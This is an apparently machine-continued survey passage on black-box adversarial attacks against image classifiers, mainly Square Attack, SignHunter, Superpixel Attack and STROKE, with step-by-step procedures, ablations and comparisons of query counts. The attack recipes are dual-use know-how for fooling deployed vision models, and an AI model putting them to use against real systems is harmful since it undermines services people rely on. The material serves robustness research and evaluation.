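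Flipping a group of signs raises a linear loss if the gradient entries whose signs were guessed wrong have a larger total magnitude than those guessed right. Suppose all entries have equal magnitude, and the starting signs are right in the first half of the list and wrong in the second. SignHunter then finds every sign in three queries, whereas flipping one value at a time would take n + 1 queries for an image with n values. A complete pass of SignHunter takes about 2n queries, or 536,406 for Inception v3, but most attacks finish long before that. If the loss is close enough to linear, a complete pass does at least as well as a one-step white-box attack.

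Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly present SignHunter as an attack that uses no prior about images, but the order in which it lists pixel values introduces one. As in RayS, the groups follow the storage order, so large groups are horizontal bands if the list runs row by row with each pixel's colours together. On a 299 × 299 picture, 64 groups are bands about five rows high. SignHunter starts with all signs equal, and its first queries move thousands of neighbouring values together. In later tests on Inception v3, the median was 95 queries, which is only enough to reach bands of about this height. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly suggested replacing the equal groups with ones that depend on the image.

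SignHunter is less effective under an ℓ2 bound because it changes every pixel value by the same amount and can't make larger changes where the gradient is large.

### Square Attack, step by step

The Parsimonious attack and SignHunter test fixed regions in a planned order. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) instead changes one randomly placed square per query. Its loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes, so here the attacker tries to lower the loss, and the label changes when it drops below zero.

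1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random.
2. Look up the side length h that the schedule gives for the current query.
3. Pick a random position for a square of h × h pixels and a random sign for each of the three colours.
4. Set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε, according to the sign for each colour.
5. Query the new picture. Keep the change if the loss falls, and otherwise restore the old values.
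6. Return to step 2 until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Values near black or white move by less than ε if the full change would take them out of the permitted range.

The schedule starts with squares that cover a share p of the picture, 5% in the ImageNet tests, and halves this share eight times. The side length is √p times the picture's width, rounded to a whole pixel. In a 224 × 224 picture, a 5% square covers about 2,509 of the 50,176 pixels and has a side of 50 pixels. Halving the area divides the side by √2, which gives 35 pixels. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the sizes are as follows.

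| Queries | Share of the picture | Side of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

The smaller squares matter only for difficult images. On ResNet-50, half of the attacks needed no more than 11 queries, enough for the stripes and about ten squares of side 50. The starting share, p, makes little difference on this network. The attack averaged fewer than 140 queries for every value of p that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried between 1.25% and 40%.

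A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so the attack can correct a change that has stopped helping. SimBA can't do this, because it never returns to a direction it has used.

### The argument for squares

The published argument for squares starts from the first convolutional layer. Suppose the attacker may change k pixels and doesn't know the filter, which covers s × s pixels. An output of the layer changes by at most ε times the sum of the filter's absolute weights, and it can change by that much only if all the pixels under the filter have changed. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore look for the shape that contains the most complete filter positions. A rectangle of a × b pixels contains

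(a − s + 1) · (b − s + 1)

positions, if both sides are at least s. For an area of 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, the counts are as follows.

| Shape | Complete filter positions |
|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 4 · 4 = 16 |
| 4 × 9 | 2 · 7 = 14 |
| 3 × 12 | 1 · 10 = 10 |
| 2 × 18 | 0 |

"Square Attack: a query-efficient black-box adversarial attack via random search" proves that, for a given number of pixels, no union of rectangles has more positions where a convolutional filter fits entirely inside it than a square does, or the closest shape to a square that the number allows.

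The argument bounds only the change in the first layer, and a large change there needn't affect the loss much. The attack also reaches the bound only if the signs of the pixel changes under the filter match the signs of its weights. A square whose changes all have the same sign meets this condition for an averaging filter, but for a filter that takes the difference between neighbouring pixels, the changes cancel everywhere inside the square. The count therefore supports changing adjacent pixels, but not changing them all in the same direction.

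For large regions of equal area, the number of positions where a 3 × 3 filter fits inside hardly depends on the region's shape. A 50 × 50 square contains 2,304 such positions, and a 25 × 100 rectangle contains 2,254, only 2% fewer. Most attacks on ResNet-50 finish while the squares are still large, so shape would make little difference to the count in those attacks.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran the attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels. It succeeded on every picture, and the average number of queries ranged from 48 to 86 across the networks. The result doesn't test the first-layer argument, because these networks use dilation only in their later layers.

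### Closeness and smoothness

Andriushchenko and colleagues separately varied whether the changed pixels were adjacent and whether their changes had the same sign, using ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet images and ε = 0.05. All the versions below started from vertical stripes and changed the same number of pixels per query, except the rectangles, whose area varied. They all had a failure rate of 0.0%, so their mean query counts are directly comparable.

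| Changed pixels | Signs | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all colours | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels into a square, while still choosing every sign independently, lowers the mean query count from 401 to 153, a factor of 2.6. Using a single sign for each colour channel in the square lowers it further to 73, a factor of 2.1. Grouping the pixels and sharing signs therefore contribute about equally. When the pixels are scattered, sharing signs lowers the mean by only 15%, presumably because gradients at distant pixels are only weakly correlated.

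Smoothness matters because neighbouring gradient entries are correlated. If all the entries in a square of side h are equal, giving every pixel the same sign has about h times as much effect as choosing each sign independently, or 50 times for the largest squares. In general, the ratio of the mean squared effects is h² times the captured share, the same gain as for fixed tiles.

It is harder to explain why changing pixels that are close together helps. If the signs are independent and the loss is linear, the pixels' contributions cancel as often as they add up, whether or not the pixels touch, so a square should have no advantage at the start of the attack. One explanation is the filter argument, that adjacent changes can produce fewer but larger changes in the first layer, which are more likely to switch ReLU units on or off.

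Another explanation concerns the search itself. A scattered set of pixels overwrites a little of everything the attack has achieved so far, while a square may land where the attack hasn't yet made any progress, so there is nothing to overwrite. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

Random rectangles needed a mean of 93 queries, compared with 73 for squares, but the difference may reflect the rectangles' sizes as well as their shapes. Although the rectangles had the same area as the squares on average, their sides varied so much that about half of them had less than 40% of the square's area.

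Giving each colour its own sign also reduces the number of queries. If all three colours share one sign, a square can only become lighter or darker, and the mean rises from 73 to 129 queries.

The attack also loses a theoretical guarantee by using smooth changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search on a smooth loss, with no bound on the perturbation, approaches a point where the gradient is zero if the random changes overlap somewhat with every direction on average. Squares whose pixels have independent signs meet this condition, but squares with a single sign don't. For example, a checkerboard pattern sums to zero over any square with an even side, so the attack can't use single-sign squares of that size to detect a gradient with this pattern. (The published counterexample uses the signs (−1)^(kl), which don't cancel in a 2 × 2 square, whereas the checkerboard signs (−1)^(k+l)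 do.) The version with the guarantee needs twice as many queries because it also searches rough directions, which seldom help.

### The one-pixel stripes

Starting from vertical stripes takes fewer queries than three other starting patterns, although it seems to contradict the preference for smooth perturbations because neighbouring columns have unrelated signs. On ResNet-50, vertical stripes need a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11, compared with 91 and 26 for an independent random sign at every pixel value. The mean is 90 for randomly placed squares and 83 for horizontal stripes. Repeated runs with different random numbers varied by only about 2 queries, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

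The starting pattern of vertical stripes varies from left to right but is constant from top to bottom. Each stripe changes the 224 pixels in its column together, so the pattern has only 224 × 3 = 672 independent signs, one for each column and colour channel. An eighth of its squared length lies in the lowest eighth of frequencies both horizontally and vertically, compared with 1/64 for independent noise.

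The filter argument doesn't explain why stripes help, since a stripe one pixel wide can't contain a complete 3 × 3 filter position. Andriushchenko and colleagues say only that they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to such patterns. Stripes may help because they can match the gradient pattern that edge detectors produce better than squares can, but this doesn't explain why vertical stripes work better than horizontal ones.

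On VGG16, the median was one query, so for at least half of the pictures, the random stripes changed the label before the attack tried any squares.

### Comparison under the ℓ∞ bound

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with earlier attacks at ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. They ran the bandit attack and SignHunter themselves on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They used the original papers' results for the Parsimonious attack and an evolutionary search over fixed tiles. The table gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

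| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack with tiles | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | – | – |
| Evolutionary search over tiles | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

On average, Square Attack needs between a third and just over half as many queries as SignHunter, the closest competitor. All of these attacks move neighbouring pixels together in some way, so the table mostly compares search procedures. The ablation is better evidence for the value of the spatial prior, because the search stays the same and the only differences are which pixels change and the signs of the changes.

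The bandit attack does better here than in its original tests because Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected an error in its published code, which had selected the correctly classified pictures without first standardising the pixel values as the network required. The correction lowered the failure rate on VGG16 from 8.4% to 2.0% under the ℓ∞ bound and from 17.2% to 10.2% under the ℓ2 bound, so the error explained part of the apparent exception on VGG16.

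Square Attack's lead is smaller in targeted attacks. On Inception v3, with a limit of 100,000 queries, it succeeded on every picture and averaged 4,584 queries. The Parsimonious attack also always succeeded but averaged 7,184, and SignHunter averaged 8,814 with a failure rate of 1.1%. In the targeted runs, Square Attack's squares started at 1% of the picture instead of 5%. A targeted perturbation has to raise the target class's score, and large uniform patches are probably too crude for that.

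The perturbations at ε = 0.05 are visible. With ε = 4/255, about a third of that size, Square Attack still succeeded on 99.7% of images on ResNet-50, but its mean query count rose from 73 to 652. On Inception v3, it failed on 5.4% of images and averaged 1,013 queries. Under an ℓ2 bound, the attack needs a different update, because it can strengthen the perturbation in one square only by weakening it in another.

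### Regions that follow the picture

A randomly placed square often crosses the outline of an object, where neighbouring gradient entries agree less often, so using one sign for the whole square may be wrong for part of it. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) uses regions that follow the colours in the picture. An earlier version appeared as a preprint in September 2023, and the newest attack in the comparisons dates from 2022.

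A superpixel is a group of pixels that are close together and similar in colour. A standard method called SLIC finds superpixels by starting from evenly spaced centres and assigning each pixel to the centre with the smallest value of

colour distance + α · spatial distance

The parameter α sets the weight of position relative to colour. At the usual setting, α = 10, the regions follow outlines but remain fairly compact. At α = 1,000, colour hardly matters and the regions become a grid of squares.

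The attack uses these regions as follows.

1. Query the picture with every value moved by −ε.
2. Divide the picture into at most four superpixels, separately for each colour, which gives up to 12 regions.
3. Take the regions in random order. Flip all the signs in a region, query, and undo the flip if the loss has got worse.
4. When all the regions have had their turn, compute four times as many superpixels and repeat step 3.

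Computing the superpixels takes no queries. If SLIC finds the maximum number each time, the attack tests 12, 48, 192 and then 768 regions. A budget of 1,000 queries then covers nearly all the regions in the fourth round, which have an average area of about 8 × 8 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture.

Oe and colleagues tested which regions work best by varying α and keeping the rest of the search the same. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 using 5,000 ImageNet pictures, ε = 4/255 and 500 queries. For each region, they measured colour variation and compactness, which is the region's area divided by the area of a circle with the same perimeter. A square scores 0.79 for compactness and a rectangle of 2 × 18 pixels scores 0.28. Regions with both little colour variation and high compactness gave the highest success rates.

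In a comparison of complete attacks on 19 ImageNet networks, nearly all of them hardened against attack, the Superpixel Attack had the highest success rate on every network with 1,000 queries. On average, it was 2.1 percentage points above the best earlier attack and 2.6 points above Square Attack. On an ordinary ResNet-50, it reached 87.3%, compared with 84.6% for Square Attack, 80.8% for SignHunter and 72.0% for the Parsimonious attack.

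The differences are small, and the success rates also count pictures that the network had misclassified before the attack. Excluding these pictures would lower all the rates but make the differences between attacks somewhat larger. The Superpixel Attack also differs from Square Attack in its search as well as its regions, since it works through a list of regions and doesn't start from stripes, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the superpixels.

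At 100 queries, SignHunter led on the ordinary ResNet-50 with 50.1%, compared with 47.5% for the Superpixel Attack and 47.6% for Square Attack. By then SignHunter is testing thin horizontal bands, which may benefit from the same sensitivity as the stripes in Square Attack. On the hardened networks, the Superpixel Attack already led at 100 queries.

### Strokes that cover one or two per cent of the picture

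Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) also search among connected regions in *STROKE*. Their attack paints thin rectangles over the picture, at any angle and in any colour. It limits the painted area, typically to 1% or 2% of the picture, instead of limiting how much each pixel can change.

Limiting the painted area is a different threat model from the ℓ∞ bound, because a stroke can turn a black pixel white. Query counts under the two limits therefore aren't comparable. On a 224 × 224 picture, 1% of the area is about 500 pixels. If the old and new colours are both random, painting over those pixels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 16, compared with about 19 for a change of 0.05 to every value. The lengths are similar, but the strokes concentrate the change in a few visible marks that look like scratches.

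The attack first adds strokes one at a time. For each, it tests 25 random candidates and keeps the one that lowers the score of the correct class the most. When the strokes cover the chosen area, it starts removing one stroke at a time, testing 25 replacements and keeping any improvement. The attack decides when to start replacing strokes from the average area covered across a batch, so individual pictures can exceed the limit.

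On ResNet-50, with a nominal area of 2% and a limit of 10,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of 500 pictures and averaged 796 queries, with each failure counted as 10,000. In reruns under the same conditions, IMPACT, an evolutionary attack with irregular patches, succeeded on 95.8% and averaged 839 queries, while a random search for a single patch succeeded on 92.4% and averaged 1,557. STROKE's main advantage over IMPACT was speed, at 0.22 seconds per picture compared with 22.5. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, STROKE succeeded 43.0% of the time, well below the 57.8% published for IMPACT.

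The stroke attack succeeded on every picture with two versions of ResNet-50 hardened against small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. It took an average of 243 and 381 queries, respectively, fewer than on the ordinary network.

One test used the same shapes as the filter argument, strokes of 18 × 2 pixels and squares of 6 × 6, which both have an area of 36 pixels. A 3 × 3 filter fits inside the square in 16 positions and cannot fit inside the stroke, yet the strokes did better on ResNet-50. They succeeded on 99.4% of the pictures with 799 queries, compared with 93.0% and 1,485 queries for the squares. Painting over a picture hides what was there and creates new edges, and a long stroke may do both more effectively than a compact square.

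Results for circles of about the same area complicate this explanation. The circles averaged 742 queries on ResNet-50, half as many as the squares, although a circle and a square of equal area are almost equally compact. On a vision transformer, the circles needed 744 queries, the strokes 1,067 and the squares 1,151. Neither compactness nor the number of filter positions explains this order.

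## How large the savings are on a like-for-like comparison

Query counts from different papers are a poor guide to the value of the spatial prior, because the attacks differ in search method, perturbation bound and loss as well as in the perturbation shapes they try. Even when one group runs all the attacks on the same pictures, ranking them by average query count can give the wrong order.

### Averages over successful attacks

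Most papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, so a method's average rises when it succeeds on a hard image. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Square Attack under an ℓ2 bound.

The ℓ2 version of the attack starts from a 5 × 5 grid of tiles and keeps the perturbation at the full permitted length. At each step, it erases the perturbation in one randomly chosen square and uses the freed length to strengthen the perturbation in another by adding a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign. The comparison also included SimBA-DCT, which adds one low-frequency cosine wave at a time, and the bandit attack with tiles. All three attacks had a bound of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. The table gives mean query counts, with failure rates in brackets. The last two columns cover only the pictures on which all three attacks succeeded.

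| Network | SimBA-DCT, all its successes | Square Attack, all its successes | SimBA-DCT, shared pictures | Square Attack, shared pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 651 (35.5%) | 1,100 (7.1%) | 647 | 352 |
| ResNet-50 | 582 (12.7%) | 616 (0.7%) | 563 | 287 |
| VGG16 | 452 (7.9%) | 377 (0.8%) | 421 | 217 |

On the Inception v3 pictures that both attacks solved, Square Attack needs 46% fewer queries than SimBA-DCT. SimBA-DCT appears to need 41% fewer when each attack is averaged over all its successes, because Square Attack's average of 1,100 also includes pictures that only it solved. If nearly all of SimBA-DCT's successes are among the shared pictures, Square Attack averaged about 350 queries on those and about 2,800 on the others it solved.

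SimBA-DCT can't run that long on a picture and still succeed. Its changes are at right angles to one another, so with the published step size of 0.2, 625 of them reach the length limit of 5. At about 1.45 queries per change, the attack reaches that limit after roughly 900 queries and then makes no further progress. Its average query count over successes therefore stays low however hard the pictures are.

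Comparing only the pictures that every attack solved removes this bias, but it also removes the hard pictures. The result then depends on which attacks are included, because adding a weak one leaves an easier set. Another option is to count each failure as the full 10,000 queries. On Inception v3, SimBA-DCT then averages about 3,970 queries and Square Attack about 1,730. This is harsh on SimBA-DCT, since an attacker could stop it after 900 queries without losing any successes. No single number can describe the trade-off between an attack that uses few queries but leaves over a third of the pictures unsolved and one that solves more pictures but uses more queries.

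The same bias can favour Square Attack. In targeted ℓ2 attacks on 200 pictures, with a limit of 60,000 queries, it averaged 19,794 queries per successful attack and the bandit attack averaged 20,489. But Square Attack failed on 33.5% of the pictures and the bandit attack on 24.5%. If each failure counts as 60,000 queries, the bandit attack averages fewer queries, about 30,200 compared with 33,300.

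### Query limits, bounds, losses and medians

A higher query limit lets an attack succeed on harder pictures. This lowers its failure rate but raises its average query count over successes, even if the attack itself hasn't changed. Square Attack does change, because it shrinks its squares more slowly when the limit is higher. Zheng and colleagues allow 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. With the lower limit, most of the targeted attacks would not succeed on a single picture.

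The bound ε can affect query counts more than the spatial prior does. When Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced ε from 0.05 to 4/255, Square Attack's mean query count rose 5- to 14-fold, depending on the network. A saving measured at one bound may therefore not hold at another, and query counts from attacks tested at different bounds aren't comparable.

The choice of loss also affects the query count. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 with two losses and a limit of 15,000 iterations. With the default margin loss, which compares the correct class with its strongest rival, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of the images and took 1,453 iterations on average. With a cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class, it succeeded on 85.0% and took 2,601. The means differ by a factor of 1.8, about the same as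 the effect of tiles on the bandit attack.

In targeted attacks, however, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the margin loss took more queries than a cross-entropy loss on the target class. They suspect this is because the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so later changes to the picture undo earlier ones.

A median is less sensitive than a mean to a few very long attacks, but it has the same bias if it covers only successes. In one test by Tariolle and Yger, a modified attack raised the success rate from 85% to 98%, yet the median rose from 335 to 756 iterations because the newly solved pictures were hard. A median over all pictures, with each failure counted as longer than any success, avoids this problem if the attack solves more than half of the pictures.

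A change to an attack can also lower the median number of queries without lowering the mean. When Square Attack changes scattered pixels with independent signs, starting from vertical stripes instead of independent noise cuts the median from 132 queries to 48 but hardly affects the mean (401 compared with 393). The stripes evidently help on easy pictures and make little difference on the hard ones that dominate the mean.

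Chance plays a smaller role in tests on 1,000 pictures. Ten runs of Square Attack on 1,000 pictures under the ℓ2 bound gave a mean of 638 queries, with a standard deviation of 12. Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, and the attacks ranked in the same order each time. Results for individual pictures varied widely, so tests on far fewer pictures are less reliable.

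### The same attack with and without spatial structure

The best evidence comes from tests that keep the search procedure fixed and change only the kind of perturbation. The table gives the number of queries or iterations without the spatial structure divided by the number with it.

| Attack | Spatial structure | Factor saved | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack, ℓ∞ | Tiles of 6 × 6 pixels | 1.7 | Mean queries on pictures that NES also solves |
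| Bandit attack, ℓ2 | Tiles of 6 × 6 pixels | 2.4 | Mean queries on pictures that NES also solves |
| NES, targeted | Lowest half of the frequencies per side | 1.8 | Median queries |
| Boundary attack | Low-frequency sidesteps | 3.6 | Median queries |
| Boundary attack | Low-frequency sidesteps | about 1.8 | Median iterations |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | Squares with one sign per colour, instead of scattered pixels with independent signs | 5.5 | Mean queries, all pictures solved |
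| Square Attack, ℓ2 | Smooth pattern in each square, instead of random signs | 1.7 | Mean queries over successes |

Most of the factors are close to 2. The boundary attack's factor of 3.6 includes the effect of a separate change that halved the number of queries per iteration, so 1.8 is the better estimate of the saving from low frequencies. Square Attack's factor of 5.5 combines the effects of grouping the changed pixels and giving them a common sign.

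The scattered version of Square Attack still has some spatial structure because it starts from vertical stripes. Removing both the stripes and the squares raises the complete attack's mean query count from 73 to 393, a factor of 5.4, and its median from 11 to 132, a factor of 12. For a typical image, spatial structure therefore saves much more than the table suggests.

Smooth patterns save the ℓ2 version of Square Attack more queries than the factor of 1.7 suggests, because that factor leaves out failed attacks. The attack failed on 3.3% of the pictures with random signs and on 0.7% with smooth patterns. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the mean falls from about 1,350 to about 680, a factor of 2.0.

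The factor by which tiling cuts the bandit attack's query count depends heavily on how one counts. Under the ℓ2 bound, it is 1.4 over each version's own successes, 1.6 with failures counted as 10,000 queries, and 2.4 on the pictures where NES also succeeds. These figures differ so much because tiling halves the failure rate, which adds many hard pictures to the tiled version's average. Counting failures as 10,000 queries only partly corrects for this, because many of the failed attacks might have needed far more.

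The same kind of tiles cut query counts by similar factors, 1.4 to 2.0, in the random-direction attack of Cheng and colleagues, which does not carry information over from earlier steps.

### Why the savings fall short of the reduction in dimension

Tiles of 6 × 6 pixels reduce the number of dimensions by a factor of 36, and a frequency ratio of 1/2 reduces it by a factor of 4. The gain, ρ · d/m, reaches these factors only if the subspace contains the whole gradient. Both attacks use their better gradient estimates to take fewer steps rather than to make fewer measurements per step, so their query counts fall by a factor of only about the square root of the gain.

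Dividing the square of the measured saving by d/m therefore gives a rough estimate of the captured share. For low-frequency NES on ResNet-50, a saving factor of 1.8 corresponds to a share of about 80%. For the bandit attack on Inception v3, factors of 1.7 and 2.4 correspond to about 8% and 16%. These two estimates should agree, since they concern the same network and the same tiles, so the difference shows how rough the square-root rule is. Both are still well above the break-even share of 1/36, or about 3%.

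An attacker who measures a few dozen of the subspace's 7,500 dimensions still knows little about the gradient within it, and each further measurement adds less. According to the error formula for independent random directions, tiles multiply the squared cosine by about 34ρ after 500 measurements but only by about 22ρ after 5,000, the most that the 10,000-query limit allows. If ρ is 16%, the cosine also cannot exceed 0.4. Some pictures may also need fine changes that no combination of tiles can produce.

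Some queries don't depend on the size of the search space. Suppose a hard-label attack uses 100 queries to estimate a gradient and 20 to return to the decision boundary. If a smooth subspace has a gain of 10, the same estimate takes 10 queries, but returning to the boundary still takes 20. The total falls from 120 to 30, a factor of 4 instead of 10. Choosing the frequency ratio by trial also takes queries that an attack on the full space wouldn't need.

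There may be few queries left to save on easy images. Square Attack's median on VGG16 is a single query, so a better search can't lower it.

### Independent tests in BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark runs attacks in a common framework, which removes many differences in code and test conditions. In the updated version, they tested 16 score-based and 13 hard-label attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with perturbation bounds of 0.03 (ℓ∞) and 3 (ℓ2), tighter than the 0.05 and 5 used in many of the original papers.

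Among score-based attacks that don't use a surrogate network, Square Attack was the best random-search method and SignHunter the best gradient-estimation method. Both change large groups of neighbouring pixels together, whereas NES draws independent noise for each pixel. In a test of different ℓ∞ bounds, NES still succeeded on only 79% of the pictures at 32/255, while every other attack reached 100%. This fits the idea that spatial structure helps, but Square Attack and SignHunter also test full-strength changes instead of tiny probes, so it's unclear from the ranking how much of their lead comes from the spatial prior.

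The hard-label results are similarly mixed. RayS, which starts with large blocks in which the perturbation has the same sign, was the best random-search method. QEBA was among the more effective attacks built on HopSkipJump, but two others reduced the perturbation at a similar rate. These rankings compare complete attacks, so they can't replace a test of one attack with and without smooth noise.

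The benchmark's average query counts include only successful attacks. To compare how hard different networks are to attack, Zheng and colleagues divide this average by the success rate. This penalises failures only lightly, because it counts a failed attack as if it used no more queries than an average success. For the ℓ2 results on Inception v3, this gives about 1,010 queries for SimBA-DCT and 1,180 for Square Attack, so SimBA-DCT would still appear ahead.

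Using a surrogate network made a larger difference than the choice of search. MCG, which combines queries with information from a surrogate, had the best score-based results, closely followed by PRGF, the surrogate-guided attack of Cheng and colleagues. CISA, which also uses a surrogate, led the hard-label attacks. According to Zheng and colleagues, most score-based attacks before 2022 improved either the query count or the success rate, while the surrogate-aided attacks improved both. The query counts don't include the resources needed to train the surrogate, which can be considerable for an ImageNet network.

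### What a change of objective adds

An attack can also save queries by keeping its spatial structure but choosing a better goal. If it only lowers the probability of the correct class, the freed probability may spread over many wrong classes, and the label changes only when one of them becomes the most probable. Tariolle and Yger call this class drift and propose opportunistic target selection as a remedy.

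1. Run the untargeted attack for a small number of iterations.
2. Find the wrong class that now has the highest probability.
3. Switch to a targeted attack on that class, and keep this target until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Tariolle and Yger tested the idea with SimBA, Square Attack and the bandit attack on five ImageNet networks. They ran 100 pictures through each attack in three modes: untargeted, with opportunistic target selection, and with an "oracle" target, the class that an earlier untargeted run had reached. The 4,500 runs used an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. SimBA used cosine waves in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. Square Attack used the cross-entropy loss because its default, the margin loss, already raises the score of the leading wrong class. The table gives success rates without and with target selection.

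| Network | SimBA | Square Attack | Bandit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77%, 78% | 100%, 100% | 47%, 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 85%, 90% | 100%, 100% | 37%, 35% |
| VGG16 | 84%, 85% | 100%, 100% | 49%, 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43%, 70% | 81%, 94% | 25%, 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46%, 52% | 100%, 100% | 28%, 24% |

Across all five networks, with each failure counted as the full budget, target selection reduced Square Attack's mean from 1,076 to 759 iterations (29.5%). SimBA's mean fell by only 4.8%, from 5,426 to 5,164, and the bandit attack's rose by 3.7%, from 3,254 to 3,374. With target selection, SimBA solved 40 more of the 500 pictures. If target selection made no difference to the others, the newly solved ones took about 6,700 iterations each, which would explain why the mean fell so little.

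These figures count iterations, and a SimBA iteration often uses two queries. Tariolle and Yger count one query per iteration for the bandit attack, but its published version measures the loss twice per step, so the attack may use more queries than they report.

The results also contain an extreme case of the bias in success-only averages. With failures excluded, the mean is about 3,170 iterations for untargeted SimBA, 720 for Square Attack and 310 for the bandit attack. The bandit attack failed on 63% of the pictures, yet it looks by far the most efficient by this measure.

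Tariolle and Yger conclude that estimating gradients already gives the bandit attack the direction that a target would supply. Another explanation is possible, because the attack's failure rate in their test was high. The bandit attack failed on at most 3.4% of the images in the re-run by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which used ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Tariolle and Yger's lower ε and limit of 5,000 iterations account for some of the difference, but the attack's settings or its memory of old corrections may have been a greater obstacle than class drift.

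The choice of target class matters more than when the attack switches to it. On ResNet-50, switching at any point between 5 and 500 iterations made no significant difference. Choosing the target class at random cut SimBA's success rate from 43% to 14% and Square Attack's from 81% to 53%. Targeting the highest-scoring wrong class on the unaltered image worked almost as well as waiting, with Square Attack succeeding on 96% of images, compared with 99% when it switched after five iterations.

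All the tests used attacks with some spatial structure, so it is unknown whether target selection would save more queries or fewer without it. For Square Attack, the saving also depends on the weaker loss. With the default margin loss on ResNet-50, target selection left the success rate at 98.7%, and the mean number of iterations rose from 1,453 to 1,583, which was not a statistically significant difference.

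## Images, models and defences that shrink the saving

Most of the savings reported so far were measured on photographs 224 or 299 pixels wide, classified by convolutional networks with ordinary training and no defence. Changing any of these conditions can shrink the saving, and some changes enlarge it.

### Small pictures

A 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, compared with 150,528 for a 224 × 224 photograph. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran the same attacks on both sizes, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, before testing their defence. The attacks below succeeded on at least 99% of the pictures, so their mean query counts are comparable.

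| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 347 | 1,406 |
| Bandit attack with tiles | 213 | 428 |
| SignHunter | 213 | 314 |
| Square Attack | 115 | 74 |

NES needs 1.6 times as many queries as the bandit attack on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 times as many on ImageNet. On two other CIFAR-10 networks, the ratios are 1.6 and 1.9. Grouping neighbouring pixels into tiles doesn't account for the whole difference, because the bandit attack also reuses gradient estimates from earlier steps.

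Small pictures leave less to save because the gain, ρ · d/m, can't exceed d/m, the factor by which the attacker reduces the dimension. Dashtbani and colleagues list tile settings of 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. If these are the widths of the coarse image, as in the bandit attack's original tests, the dimension falls by a factor of 2.6 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. An attacker who keeps the number of queries per step unchanged can reduce the total number of queries by at most about the square root of that factor, which is 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on ImageNet.

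Coarser tiles would raise the limit, but they soon become too crude. Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels divide a 224-pixel photograph into 784 areas but a CIFAR-10 picture into only 16, too few to separate an animal's head from the background. Square Attack has the same limit. Its first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 2,500 pixels on ImageNet and 49 on CIFAR-10, and these numbers are also the largest possible gains from giving all the pixels in a square the same sign. This agrees with the frequency-band experiment, in which restricting the attack to low frequencies didn't help on CIFAR-10.

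Square Attack needs fewer queries on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet's larger images aren't the only difference. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so another class often scores close to the correct one, and under the same ε more pixel values contribute to the loss. The drop in queries doesn't occur under ℓ2 bounds. With a bound of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, Square Attack's mean rises from 830 queries on CIFAR-10 to 1,264 on ImageNet, and the bandit attack's rises from 961 to 2,308.

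### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers and combines information across patches in attention layers. Javeri and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, using ε = 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries. Without a defence, the bandit attack with tiles succeeded on 87.1% of pictures on ResNet-50 and 76.5% on the transformer, while Square Attack succeeded on 99.5% and 97.9%. *Dashed Line Defense* reports that, with a limit of 2,500 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 98.4% of pictures on a WideResNet and 84.9% on MaxViT-T, which combines attention with convolutions.

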